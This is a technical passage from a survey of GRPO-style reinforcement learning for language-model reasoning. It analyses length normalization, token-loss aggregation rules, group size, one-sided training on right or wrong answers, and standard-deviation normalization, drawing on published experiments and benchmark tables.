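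One can also work out the effect for any mix of lengths. Let $m_+$ be the average of $1/|o|$ over the model's correct answers to a question, and $m_-$ the same average over its incorrect ones. In large groups with one update per batch, the correct answers contribute $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}\;\nabla(p\,m_+)$ to the average update and the incorrect ones contribute $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}\;\nabla\big((1-p)\,m_-\big)$. Expanding both with the product rule gives

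$$\frac{(1-p)\,m_++p\,m_-}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\;\nabla p\;+\;\sqrt{p(1-p)}\;\nabla(m_+-m_-)$$

The first term still raises the success rate, but its weight now depends on answer length. The second term makes correct answers shorter and incorrect answers longer, whether or not that helps the model answer correctly.

This supports Liu and colleagues' claim about wrong answers, but it doesn't imply that answers get longer overall. If right and wrong answers have the same lengths and a change to the model lengthens both alike, $m_+-m_-$ stays at zero and the second term has no effect. If wrong answers are already longer, lengthening everything by 10% reduces $m_+$ more than $m_-$, so the second term penalizes the change. The model can benefit from the division only by treating right and wrong answers differently, for example by continuing to write when it can't find a solution.

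### Three ways to add up token losses

GRPO averages the per-token loss over each answer's tokens and then over answers. *DAPO* instead averages it over all the tokens in the group. Dr. GRPO sums it over each answer's tokens and divides by a constant $C$, such as the maximum number of tokens the model may generate.

| Method | Weight on each token of answer $i$ | Which answers gain influence | Gradient of the whole answer's log-probability? |
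|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | $\dfrac{A_i}{G\,\lvert o_i\rvert}$ | Short ones, per token | No, each answer's gradient shrinks by its own length |
| DAPO | $\dfrac{A_i}{\sum_j\lvert o_j\rvert}$ | Long ones, in total | Yes, times a factor that varies between groups |
| Dr. GRPO | $\dfrac{A_i}{G\,C}$ | Long ones, in total | Yes, times a constant |

Take a group with two right answers of 400 tokens, three wrong ones of 200 and three wrong ones of 2,000. With the usual advantages and $C=3{,}000$, these are the weights per token, in millionths:

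| | Right | Short wrong | Long wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-answer average | +541 | −361 | −36 |
| Average over all tokens | +234 | −78 | −78 |
| Constant divisor | +72 | −24 | −24 |

(Dr. GRPO also leaves out the standard-deviation division, but the last row keeps it so that only the treatment of length differs.)

Averaging over all tokens does not completely remove the effect of length, because an answer's own tokens are part of the divisor. If the other seven answers in a group total 7,000 tokens, a wrong answer of 2,000 tokens gets 20% less weight per token than one of 200, compared with 90% less under GRPO's rule. Groups with long answers also count for less than groups with short ones. Both effects nearly vanish if the trainer divides by the number of tokens in a large batch instead of in each group, but only a constant divisor removes them entirely.

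The usual argument for GRPO's rule is that averaging over tokens keeps a few very long answers from dominating the gradient step. If each token's gradient is about equally noisy, the sum for a 2,000-token answer has ten times the variance of the sum for a 200-token answer.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Balanced Aggregation*, object to averaging over all tokens for a related reason. Wrong answers tend to be longer, so they contribute more tokens. In the example group, the downward weight summed over tokens is 2.75 times the upward weight. Huang and colleagues call this *sign-length coupling*. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) raises the same objection and calls the result a systematic negative bias.

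The ratio of 2.75 is not a bias relative to the success rate. Dividing by a constant gives the same ratio, and with mean-centred rewards the average update is then proportional to the gradient of the success rate. Tokens that don't affect whether the answer is right contribute nothing on average, however many there are. The extra tokens do add noise, which may be reason enough to limit them.

Some preference-learning losses, such as SimPO, also average over tokens. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents this averaging as a way to stop the loss from favouring short answers, whose summed log-probabilities are naturally higher.

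### The Dr. GRPO experiment

Liu and colleagues tested their argument by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a base model, once with GRPO and once with Dr. GRPO. Both runs used questions from the MATH training set and right-or-wrong rewards. They then evaluated both trained models on five mathematics benchmarks.

In both runs, answers grew longer as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On the benchmarks, incorrect answers were substantially shorter with Dr. GRPO. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy did not fall, so the main gain was that the model used fewer tokens. They saw a similar difference in length with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that they had first trained further on mathematical text.

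Dr. GRPO's best-known result is a 7-billion-parameter model that scored 43.3% on AIME 2024 after 27 hours of training on eight A100 GPUs. The paper compares this model with other groups' models but not with a GRPO run on the same recipe, so the score is weak evidence about the effect of either normalization.

Liu and colleagues do not test Dr. GRPO's two changes separately. Removing the division by length is the more direct explanation for the shorter wrong answers, but removing the division by standard deviation also changes the size of the updates and the weight of each question, which could affect length.

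*Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) separates the two changes in a small experiment, training a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K for 80 steps. Replacing the length divisor with a constant did not consistently beat standard GRPO across the two random seeds. Also removing the standard-deviation division gave accuracies of 52.9% and 54.4%, against 52.6% for a standard run, but the larger gain is about the size of the difference between seeds. Accuracy also can't settle the question, because Liu and colleagues' main claim is about length.

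The length division is older than GRPO. Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they examined divide by answer length, although PPO's formula does not. They suspect that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where every sequence fills the same fixed length and dividing by it is harmless. Researchers who saw answers lengthen under PPO may therefore have been using the same division.

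### Does growing length show the bias?

Liu and colleagues also measured answers before and after DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning. They gave 500 MATH questions to DeepSeek-V3-Base and to R1-Zero, the model that DeepSeek trained from it with GRPO. These are the average lengths, in characters:

| | DeepSeek-V3-Base | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 621 | 4,965 |
| Incorrect answers | 1,039 | 8,206 |

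Incorrect answers were 1.67 times as long as correct ones before training and 1.65 times as long after it. Both kinds grew about eightfold. If dividing by length had driven the growth, the ratio should have risen. The comparison is rough, because R1-Zero solves most of the questions that the base model got wrong, and its remaining errors come from harder questions. Still, the growth looks more like a general change in how the model writes than the result of an incentive to lengthen wrong answers.

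Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to difficulty, since hard questions need longer answers and produce more errors, but that can't be the whole explanation. Song and Zheng (2025), in *Walk Before You Run! Concise LLM Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, compared answers to the same question from two models distilled from R1, and the correct ones were usually still shorter. A model may write more when it can't find a solution.

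*On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports the clearest sign of the predicted effect. During training of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, two methods produced incorrect answers much longer than correct ones: GRPO with per-answer averaging, and DRPO. Because DRPO also showed the gap, per-answer averaging is not the only possible cause.

Evidence from training on wrong answers is harder to interpret. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports longer outputs when a model trains on both right and wrong answers than when it trains on right ones alone, and attributes this to the length division. But that comparison adds the wrong answers while keeping the division, so it can't separate their effects. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models trained on only right or only wrong answers showed the same performance trends with and without Liu and colleagues'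 correction.

Longer answers can also be useful. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning on open base models, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Math model went from about 300 tokens per answer to over 1,200 in 80 iterations, while its performance more than tripled. The study also describes unhealthy growth, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches the length limit. Training does not always lengthen answers. In *HAPO* (2025), training a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward for correctness alone cut its average answer from 7,710 tokens to 5,674 and raised its average accuracy from 64.1% to 66.0%.

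Length limits also favour shorter answers, whatever the aggregation rule, because a trainer usually cuts off answers at some maximum length and marks them wrong. *DAPO* found that this can penalize sound reasoning just for being long, and that leaving cut-off answers out of the loss raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36. It then added an explicit length penalty that is zero up to 16,384 tokens and falls steadily to −1 at 20,480.

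GRPO's standardization can magnify such penalties. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for a correct answer and subtracts *DAPO*'s penalty. If all eight answers in a group are correct but one runs about 410 tokens over the threshold, that answer earns 0.9. Dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of −2.65, the same as a wrong answer would get among seven right ones. *DAPO* avoids this case because it discards groups in which every answer is correct.

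Song and Zheng use the effect deliberately, to reward short answers only when they are correct. In the second stage of their training, if every answer to a question is correct, each earns a bonus of $\lambda$ times the unused share of the length limit. Standardizing cancels $\lambda$, so any positive value gives the same advantages. After this stage, their 7-billion-parameter model wrote shorter answers, and its average score on five benchmarks rose from 55.3 to 56.1.

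### Changing only the aggregation rule

*DAPO* gives two reasons for averaging over all tokens. Per-answer averaging makes it harder to learn from good long answers, and it fails to penalize the gibberish and repetition common in very long bad ones. In experiments with a 32-billion-parameter model, the switch raised the AIME 2024 score from 41 to 42, the smallest gain from any of the system's five changes. The test has 30 questions, each attempted 32 times, so one point is an average gain of 0.3 questions per run through the test. *DAPO* defends the change mainly by reporting that the length and randomness of the model's outputs rose more steadily during training.

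Huang and colleagues ran a fuller comparison. They kept the rest of *DAPO*'s method fixed, used groups of 16, and trained two models on two sets of mathematics questions for 500 steps. Besides the two existing rules, they tested their own, *Balanced Aggregation*, which averages over the tokens of all the right answers, does the same for the wrong answers, and weights the two averages by the number of answers behind each. These are the average accuracies on six benchmarks, in percent, at the best point in training and at the end:

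| Model and training set | Per-answer | All tokens | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DAPO-17k | 35.8, then 34.5 | 36.0, then 33.6 | 36.3, then 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Polaris | 34.1, then 31.7 | 35.4, then 32.9 | 34.2, then 33.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO-17k | 49.5, then 44.8 | 48.8, then 43.6 | 49.3, then 47.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, Polaris | 48.1, then 46.1 | 48.4, then 43.5 | 48.8, then 46.4 |

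Averaging over all tokens reached a higher peak than per-answer averaging in three of the four settings, but it finished lower in three of the four. Per-answer averaging, which Liu and colleagues call biased, therefore often produced the better final model.

Huang and colleagues attribute the results to answer length. They reason that per-answer averaging should do worse when lengths vary a lot, and averaging over all tokens should do worse when wrong answers are much longer than right ones. They measured more variation in length in the 7-billion-parameter model and a larger length gap between right and wrong answers in the smaller one, and conclude that each model suits a different rule. The table supports this only partly, since the 7-billion-parameter model finished higher with per-answer averaging on one training set. With only two models, other differences between them could also explain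 the pattern.

They also plot the value of the loss, which stayed near zero for the other two rules but well above it for the all-token average. They take this as a sign of unbalanced gradients, but it follows from the token counts alone. In the example group with 400-token right answers, the all-token loss is +0.33 before any update because the wrong answers have more tokens. Like the value of $J$, the loss is a poor measure of whether the model is improving.

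Balanced Aggregation finished first in three of the four settings. In the example group, it gives every token of a wrong answer a weight of −66 millionths regardless of the answer's length, so it does not penalize tokens in long wrong answers less than those in short ones. Some incentive to lengthen wrong answers remains, because if they all double in length, the weight on each of their tokens halves, as in GRPO.

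### The same division in GSPO

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO), the variant with one probability ratio per answer, also clips whole answers instead of single tokens. Its ratio is

$$s_i=\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(o_i\mid q)}\right)^{1/|o_i|}$$

The root keeps the ratio from becoming extremely large. If an update makes every token 0.1% more probable, a 200-token answer becomes 1.22 times as probable and a 2,000-token answer 7.4 times, but $s_i$ is 1.001 for both. *ReSPO* (2026) objects that two answers can thus get the same correction even though their probabilities have changed by very different amounts. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) says the root reduces variance but introduces bias. The correction may matter little in practice. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) removed it from a GSPO-style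 method but kept the clipping, and the learning curves with and without it mostly overlapped for a 30-billion-parameter model.

The exponent has another consequence. Differentiating $s_iA_i$ gives

$$s_i\,A_i\,\frac{1}{|o_i|}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)$$

On the first update after sampling, $s_i=1$ and this equals GRPO's gradient, including the division by length. GSPO works with whole answers, but it does not follow the gradient of a whole answer's log-probability.

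In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with GRPO and with GSPO, changing only the loss. Its answers grew longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO. Both losses divide by length, so the division alone can't determine whether answers get longer or shorter. The training data also matter. With GSPO, answers shrank when the model trained only on visual reasoning questions, but grew when it also trained on *DAPO*'s harder mathematics problems.

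Their explanation for the difference between the methods is that GRPO roughly balances the pushes from right and wrong answers, which fits the calculation with $m_+$ and $m_-$, while GSPO does not. GSPO clips far more tokens, because clipping an answer removes all its tokens, and the usual clipping limits remove more wrong answers than right ones. The right answers then dominate the update, and among them dividing by length favours short ones.

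The proposed remedy, LUSPO, cancels the division by multiplying each answer's term by its length. It beat GSPO on AIME 2024 by up to 2.9% with a 7-billion-parameter model and up to 6.9% with a 30-billion-parameter one. It also made answers lengthen faster, whereas Dr. GRPO, which removes the same division from GRPO, kept them shorter.

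## Do training experiments support the comparison reading?

The algebra shows that GRPO compares right answers with wrong ones, but it doesn't show that this comparison is why training works. If it is, training with two answers per question should work nearly as well as training with sixteen, and training on only right or only wrong answers should work clearly worse than training on both.

The rival reading, that GRPO does gradient ascent on the success rate $p$, also predicts that pairs will work, because the average update of 2-GRPO is exactly $\nabla p$. The two readings make different predictions about one-sided training. With one update per batch and no length normalization, giving each right answer a weight of +1 and ignoring the wrong ones produces an average update of $\nabla p$. Giving each wrong answer a weight of −1 and ignoring the right ones produces $-\nabla(1-p)$, which is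 also $\nabla p$. These two methods are REINFORCE with fixed baselines of 0 and 1. Both have the same average update as 2-GRPO and differ from it only in noise.

### Two answers against sixteen

Wu and colleagues compared groups of two with groups of sixteen on two Qwen2.5-Math base models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1. They trained all three on 7,500 MATH questions, and also trained the two base models on 7,500 questions drawn at random from the DAPO-Math dataset. Each run made ten passes through its questions, generating 150,000 answers with groups of two and 1.2 million with groups of sixteen.

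They then made 32 attempts at each problem in five mathematics benchmarks. Averaging their scores over the benchmarks gives these percentages:

| Model and training set | One attempt, untrained | One attempt, pairs | One attempt, sixteen | Pass@32, pairs | Pass@32, sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B, MATH | 18.1 | 33.4 | 34.3 | 54.5 | 55.6 |
| Qwen 7B, MATH | 21.3 | 40.4 | 39.9 | 57.8 | 56.2 |
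| Distilled 1.5B, MATH | 33.3 | 42.2 | 43.8 | 61.7 | 63.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B, DAPO-Math | 18.1 | 33.9 | 35.9 | 55.1 | 55.6 |
| Qwen 7B, DAPO-Math | 21.3 | 41.7 | 42.9 | 59.7 | 57.9 |

Wu and colleagues report that 2-GRPO kept 98.1% of the performance of groups of sixteen and took 21% of the training time.

The 98.1% figure somewhat overstates how well pairs did, because it includes the accuracy the models had before training. Over the five settings, average single-attempt accuracy rose from 22.4% to 38.3% with pairs and to 39.4% with groups of sixteen. Pairs therefore achieved about 94% of the improvement that groups of sixteen did.

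The results behind the average also differ between models. With the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, pairs had lower single-attempt accuracy in all 15 comparisons, by up to 4.4 points. With the 7-billion-parameter model, pairs had higher accuracy in six of ten comparisons.

The largest loss was on AIME 2025. After training with groups of sixteen, the distilled model solved 56.4% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts, but after training with pairs it solved only 46.8%. The competition has 30 problems, so this is a loss of about three. On the same measure, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on MATH did 4.6 points better with pairs. Wu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so changes of this size could be due to chance.

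Pairs become less efficient as a model improves, because more of them contain two right answers and give no signal. Wu and colleagues therefore tested a version that replaces unanimous pairs with new ones, as *DAPO* does with its groups. In a longer run on MATH, this version reached higher test scores than groups of sixteen did, and took less time. They also report that 2-GRPO was effective on geometry problems with diagrams and on programming.

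### What the pairs experiment leaves open

Both readings predict that pairs will work, so this result doesn't favour either. It does count against the common belief that GRPO needs large groups to estimate the success rate accurately.

The runs also differed in more than group size. Every update used 512 answers, so an update with pairs covered eight times as many questions as one with groups of sixteen. Ten passes through the data therefore took about 290 updates with pairs and 2,340 with groups of sixteen. To compensate, Wu and colleagues raised the learning rate for pairs from $10^{-6}$ to $8\times10^{-6}$. They also suggest that pairs may help on hard questions by updating the policy more often, but in these runs the policy was updated only an eighth as often with pairs.

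A useful control would be to train with groups of sixteen for the same 290 updates at the higher learning rate. That would also use 0.15 million answers, enough for about one and a quarter passes through the questions. If the result matched 2-GRPO, the savings would come from taking larger steps on fewer answers, and pairing would contribute little.

In a further experiment on MATH, Wu and colleagues omitted the division by the standard deviation and compared groups of 2, 4, 8 and 16 over the same number of passes. All four group sizes improved along similar curves, and the training reward rose with the total number of answers. Groups of four and eight did slightly worse on the test set. Wu and colleagues suggest that pairs may stabilize training, but they leave further study to later work.

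### Training on right answers only

In *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) measured how much worse training works without the wrong answers. They used RAFT, a form of rejection sampling that trains only on right answers. A second version, RAFT++, adds probability ratios and clipping, which makes it similar to GRPO with the wrong answers removed.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on Numina-Math, a collection of about 860,000 problems, with four answers per question. They tuned each method separately and averaged 16 attempts per problem on three benchmarks:

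| Method | Answers used | Qwen 7B | Llama 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | none | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | right | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | right | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE with rewards of ±1 | right and wrong | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| GRPO | right and wrong | 56.3 | 28.4 |
| PPO | right and wrong | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| Iterative DPO | right–wrong pairs | 48.8 | not reported |
| Reinforce-Rej | right and wrong, mixed groups only | 56.4 | 28.5 |

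RAFT++, which trains only on correct answers, came within 0.2 points of GRPO on the Qwen model and within 0.8 on the Llama model. REINFORCE trained on both correct and wrong answers and did worse than RAFT++ on both models.

The result for iterative DPO is some evidence against the claim that GRPO is secretly DPO. Iterative DPO repeatedly generates answers from recent versions of the model and applies DPO's loss to them, which explicitly contrasts right and wrong answers. It scored 7.5 points below GRPO and 3.5 below plain RAFT, which doesn't contrast answers. However, Xiong and colleagues ran iterative DPO in a different codebase, so some of the gap may come from the implementation. In Li and colleagues' experiments, TRPA, which also applies DPO's loss to newly generated answers, did about as well as GRPO.

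The wrong answers did matter later in training. RAFT++ improved faster than GRPO at first, slowed after about 100 iterations, and ended slightly behind. Its *entropy*, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, also fell much faster. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the model stopped exploring alternative solutions. When they raised the upper clipping limit from 20% to 28% on the Llama model, entropy stayed higher and RAFT++ performed better late in training. Wrong answers therefore seem to help preserve variety, but a looser clipping limit can provide some of the same benefit.

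### Is the benefit contrast or discarding groups?

Xiong and colleagues investigated why GRPO beats REINFORCE by adding GRPO's features one at a time on the Llama model, starting from REINFORCE with rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline. Removing the groups in which every answer was wrong gave the largest rise in training reward. Removing only the all-correct groups did little. They then removed both kinds, which they call Reinforce-Rej, and found that also dividing the rewards by the standard deviation added almost nothing. They conclude that GRPO's main advantage comes from discarding all-wrong and all-correct groups, especially the all-wrong ones, and not from normalizing rewards.

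These two explanations overlap because GRPO discards unanimous groups by subtracting the group mean. The all-wrong groups do harm here because using rewards of ±1 without a baseline is equivalent to using a fixed baseline of 50% on every question. That is far too high for a question the model almost never solves, so each wrong answer gets a large negative weight. A baseline close to the true success rate would remove most of this noise without discarding any groups.

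They report that mean-centring alone did not improve the reward and moved the model further from its starting point, which is hard to explain. With groups of four and rewards of ±1, GRPO's advantages are almost the same as mean-centred rewards. They are equal when the group splits evenly and 15% larger when it splits one to three. GRPO scored 4.2 points above REINFORCE on this model, so centring alone should have helped too. Some other difference between the runs, or chance, may be responsible. Because the two methods are so similar at this group size, the experiment can reveal very little about the effect of dividing by the standard deviation.

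Reinforce-Rej is more informative because it doesn't balance the two sides. In a group with one right answer and three wrong ones, its total weights are +1 and −3, while GRPO's are equal and opposite. Davis and Recht's formula also gives it different question weights:

$$h'(p)=2-p^3-(1-p)^3$$

The slope for Reinforce-Rej is 1.14 at $p=0.05$ and 1.75 at $p=0.5$, so the harder question counts about two thirds as much as the easier one. Under GRPO with groups of four, the harder question counts 6% more. Reinforce-Rej still matched GRPO to within 0.1 points on both models. In this setting, neither an exact balance between right and wrong answers nor a moderate change in the question weights seems to matter much.

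### Training on wrong answers only

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested both halves of the contrast. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 MATH problems with eight answers per question. One run updated the model only on right answers, with a reward of +1, and another only on wrong answers, with a reward of −1. They then sampled 256 answers to each test problem and estimated pass@k for values of $k$ from 1 to 256. These are the results for 1 and 256 attempts, in percent:

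| Training | MATH, 1 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 | AIME 2025, 256 | AMC 2023, 1 | AMC 2023, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
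| Weighted-REINFORCE | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

GRPO raised single-attempt scores on MATH by 13.1 points. Training on wrong answers alone raised them by 12.5, and training on right answers alone by 10.9. The model can evidently get most of GRPO's gain from either kind of answer alone, as the success-rate reading predicts.

The two halves have very different effects when the model gets many attempts. After training on right answers only, the model did worse on MATH than the untrained model with four or more attempts. After GRPO, it did worse with sixteen or more. Training on wrong answers only never took the model below its starting level on any of the three benchmarks. The MATH results are the most reliable, since a single AIME problem changes the AIME score by 3.3 points.

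*Weighted-REINFORCE*, which Zhu and colleagues propose as a compromise, gives right answers a reward of 0.1 and wrong ones −1. This is REINFORCE with a fixed baseline of 0.91, multiplied by 1.1, so its average update is still proportional to $\nabla p$. On a question that the model solves half the time, the wrong answers have ten times the total weight of the right ones. The method beat GRPO in five of the table's six columns and tied in the other, so the equal and opposite total weights that GRPO gives right and wrong answers don't appear to be essential.

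Wu and colleagues also argue that baseline accuracy can't explain GRPO's success, because GRPO often beats methods with more accurate baselines. GRPO did beat PPO by 3.8 points on Xiong and colleagues' Qwen model, but the two are about level on MATH and AMC 2023 here. PPO's critic also has to learn its estimates, so it isn't necessarily more accurate than the mean of a group.

Zhu and colleagues repeated the comparison with Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long passage of reasoning, and trained it in its non-reasoning mode. On single attempts at MATH, it reached 94.0% after training only on wrong answers and 93.9% with GRPO, close to the 94.5% it scored in its reasoning mode before this training. Training only on right answers brought no improvement and substantially reduced pass@k on MATH and AMC 2023. Removing wrong answers from the contrast therefore clearly hurt performance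 in this experiment, while removing right answers did not.

Both models come from the Qwen family, which limits how far the finding extends. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter model already solved 96.9% of the MATH problems at least once in 256 attempts. When training makes its mistakes less probable, there is usually a correct solution that can become more probable. This would be less true of a model that rarely produces correct solutions. Zhu and colleagues recommend their weighted method for models with strong prior knowledge, such as the Qwen models.

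### Why do the two halves behave differently?

If both one-sided methods follow $\nabla p$ on average, something other than the average must explain why only one of them reduces variety.

Noise is a likely cause. Suppose a model always solves a question, using solution A half the time and solution B the other half. Training on right answers makes whichever solution comes up more likely to come up again. These updates cancel on average, but because each one reinforces itself, the model can lose one of the solutions by chance. Training on wrong answers makes no update here because there are none, and GRPO makes no update because all answers in the group get the same reward. In this example, comparing answers protects variety by removing noise, without changing the objective.

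Zhu and colleagues explain the difference through single tokens. Raising the probability of a token from a right answer lowers the probability of every alternative, including ones that would also have led to a right answer. Lowering the probability of a token from a wrong answer raises the alternatives' scores in proportion to their current probabilities, so an alternative at 0.3 gets three times the increase of one at 0.1. The model therefore shifts toward tokens that were already likely. The updates also stop once the model no longer makes mistakes.

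This describes a single update on a sampled token. The two one-sided updates are still equal when averaged over all the answers the model could give. The difference must come from the limited number of samples, from length normalization, or from making several updates on the same batch, as Zhu and colleagues did.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, question whether the effects of training only on wrong answers carry over to methods that train on both right and wrong answers. At each of several earlier checkpoints, they measure whether the updates from answers with positive and negative advantages would make the fully trained model's responses more or less probable.

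Wang and colleagues tested GRPO on function calling, a simulated customer-service task and MATH, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. In all three settings, the positive updates moved the model towards its final responses and the negative updates moved it away. They suggest that the negative updates keep the model exploring.

DPO behaved differently on prompts from outside its training data. At first the preferred answers moved the model towards its final responses and the rejected answers moved it away, but later in training these effects reversed. The same reversal appeared in a single run of DPO on fresh answers from the current model. PPO, trained on prompts from the same dataset, behaved like GRPO. This is some evidence that sharing a contrastive form doesn't make GRPO and DPO behave alike over a whole training run, even when both use fresh answers. The evidence is indirect, however,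 because GRPO and DPO were not trained on the same task.

Under the success-rate reading, the average gradients of GRPO's two halves on any one question point the same way, so their steady opposition is also unexpected. The sampling settings may partly explain it on MATH. Wang and colleagues sampled answers at a temperature of 0.6, which favours text to which the model already assigns high probability. Reinforcing such answers, right or wrong, makes the model more predictable still and moves it towards the final responses, which always use the most probable token. Penalizing such answers has the reverse effect. But the opposition also appeared on the other two tasks, where the temperature was 1 and length normalization might be responsible.

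Wang and colleagues varied the weight of GRPO's negative updates, but did not train with either the positive or the negative updates removed. They tuned the weight on validation data, reducing it by 10% for MATH, increasing it by up to 80% for customer service, and periodically reducing it by at most 0.1% for function calling. All three versions beat standard GRPO on average over three training runs. A 0.1% change could hardly have a real effect, so at least the function-calling gain was probably due to chance. The other two versions changed the weight in opposite directions.

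In the DPO experiments, dropping the rejected answers early in training lowered the model's win rate, and so did dropping the preferred answers later. The contrast between preferred and rejected answers therefore seems more important to DPO than to GRPO in the mathematics experiments.

### Removing only the standard-deviation division

The experiments described so far concern the contrast between answers, which comes from subtracting the group's mean reward. Other experiments keep the subtraction and test the division by the standard deviation, the step that changes GRPO's objective when groups have more than three answers.

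With right-or-wrong rewards, removing the division usually makes little difference. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning model, compares dividing within each group, normalizing over a minibatch of many questions, and not normalizing at all. The choice did not significantly affect evaluation scores or the growth of answer length. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compares the same kinds of options and finds similar performance for all three. In Heckel and colleagues' experiment on arithmetic puzzles, GRPO and RLOO, which omits the division, levelled off at about the same success rate.

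The smallest of these tests, in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, is too noisy to detect a modest effect. Removing both the division and the length normalization produced a gain about the size of the difference between seeds. None of the other variants, including one that reinforces only above-average answers and one that divides by the mean, beat the standard run on both seeds. Every variant was still changing when training stopped.

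The calculated difficulty weights would suggest a small effect for groups of ordinary size. The division also makes the gradient larger in every update, but optimizers such as Adam, which Wu and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues used, largely cancel a constant change in gradient size. That leaves a mild shift in weight between questions, which an experiment with one or two runs per setting could easily miss.

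With graded rewards, the effect can be larger and depends on what the scores mean. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as the answer's true quality plus random error. When the answers in a group are about equally good, most of the spread in their scores is error, and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales that error up to the size of a real difference in quality. In the paper's experiments with a reward model trained on preferences, removing the division improved the quality and variety of the model's answers. Removing it had little effect with sparse rewards without such error.

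*AlphaBet* tested the forecasting bias by training GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, using either squared error or a logarithmic score as the reward. With either reward, the division made the forecasts progressively worse by both measures, although the model remained about as good at picking the most likely outcome. Most of the damage was to calibration, because the stated probabilities became too extreme.

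The division also had a measurable effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments, where rewards depend on the rest of the group. When they trained their model with the division on the four-option task, the best option's share came within 0.01 of the predicted value for groups of four and eight. The division can thus change which answers the model settles on, as predicted, when the rewards allow it.

Removing the division can also do harm. *GDPO* (2026), which proposes normalizing each reward separately when there are several, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with rewards for both correctness and format. These are averages over five runs, in percent:

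| Method | Average accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 17.9 | 4.7 |
| GRPO | 30.2 | 76.3 |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| GDPO | 32.8 | 80.7 |

Without the division, the model learned to make correct calls almost as well but never learned the format. *GDPO* takes this as a sign of instability. Another possible explanation is that when the answers in a group differ only in format, the division scales that difference up to the same size as a difference in correctness. Without it, the format reward may be too small for the model to learn from. Giving the format reward more weight could perhaps have the same benefit.

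### What published training recipes do

DeepSeek's original recipe divides by each group's standard deviation, and *DAPO* keeps that step although it changes much else. Mistral chose minibatch normalization for *Magistral*, citing Liu and colleagues' concern about difficulty bias. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* also adopts normalization over the batch, as the theoretically sounder and marginally better option. Neither *AlphaBet* nor Gao and colleagues divide by a standard deviation.

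Normalizing over a batch removes GRPO's difficulty weights, as Dr. GRPO does, but it still compares answers to the same question if the baseline is the group mean.

Some trainers drop that comparison too. *Part I* (2025), a study of reinforcement-learning techniques for reasoning models, describes a form of batch normalization that subtracts the mean reward of the whole batch. If the batch average is 50%, eight right answers to an easy question all get positive advantages, even though their rewards are equal. REINFORCE++ also normalizes over the batch. Its inventors argue that too much competition within one question encourages a model to exploit flaws in the reward, especially when its answers are very similar. With a large batch, the batch mean acts as a nearly fixed baseline, so the average update still follows the success rate. The updates are noisier than GRPO's, though, because one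 baseline can't suit both easy and hard questions.
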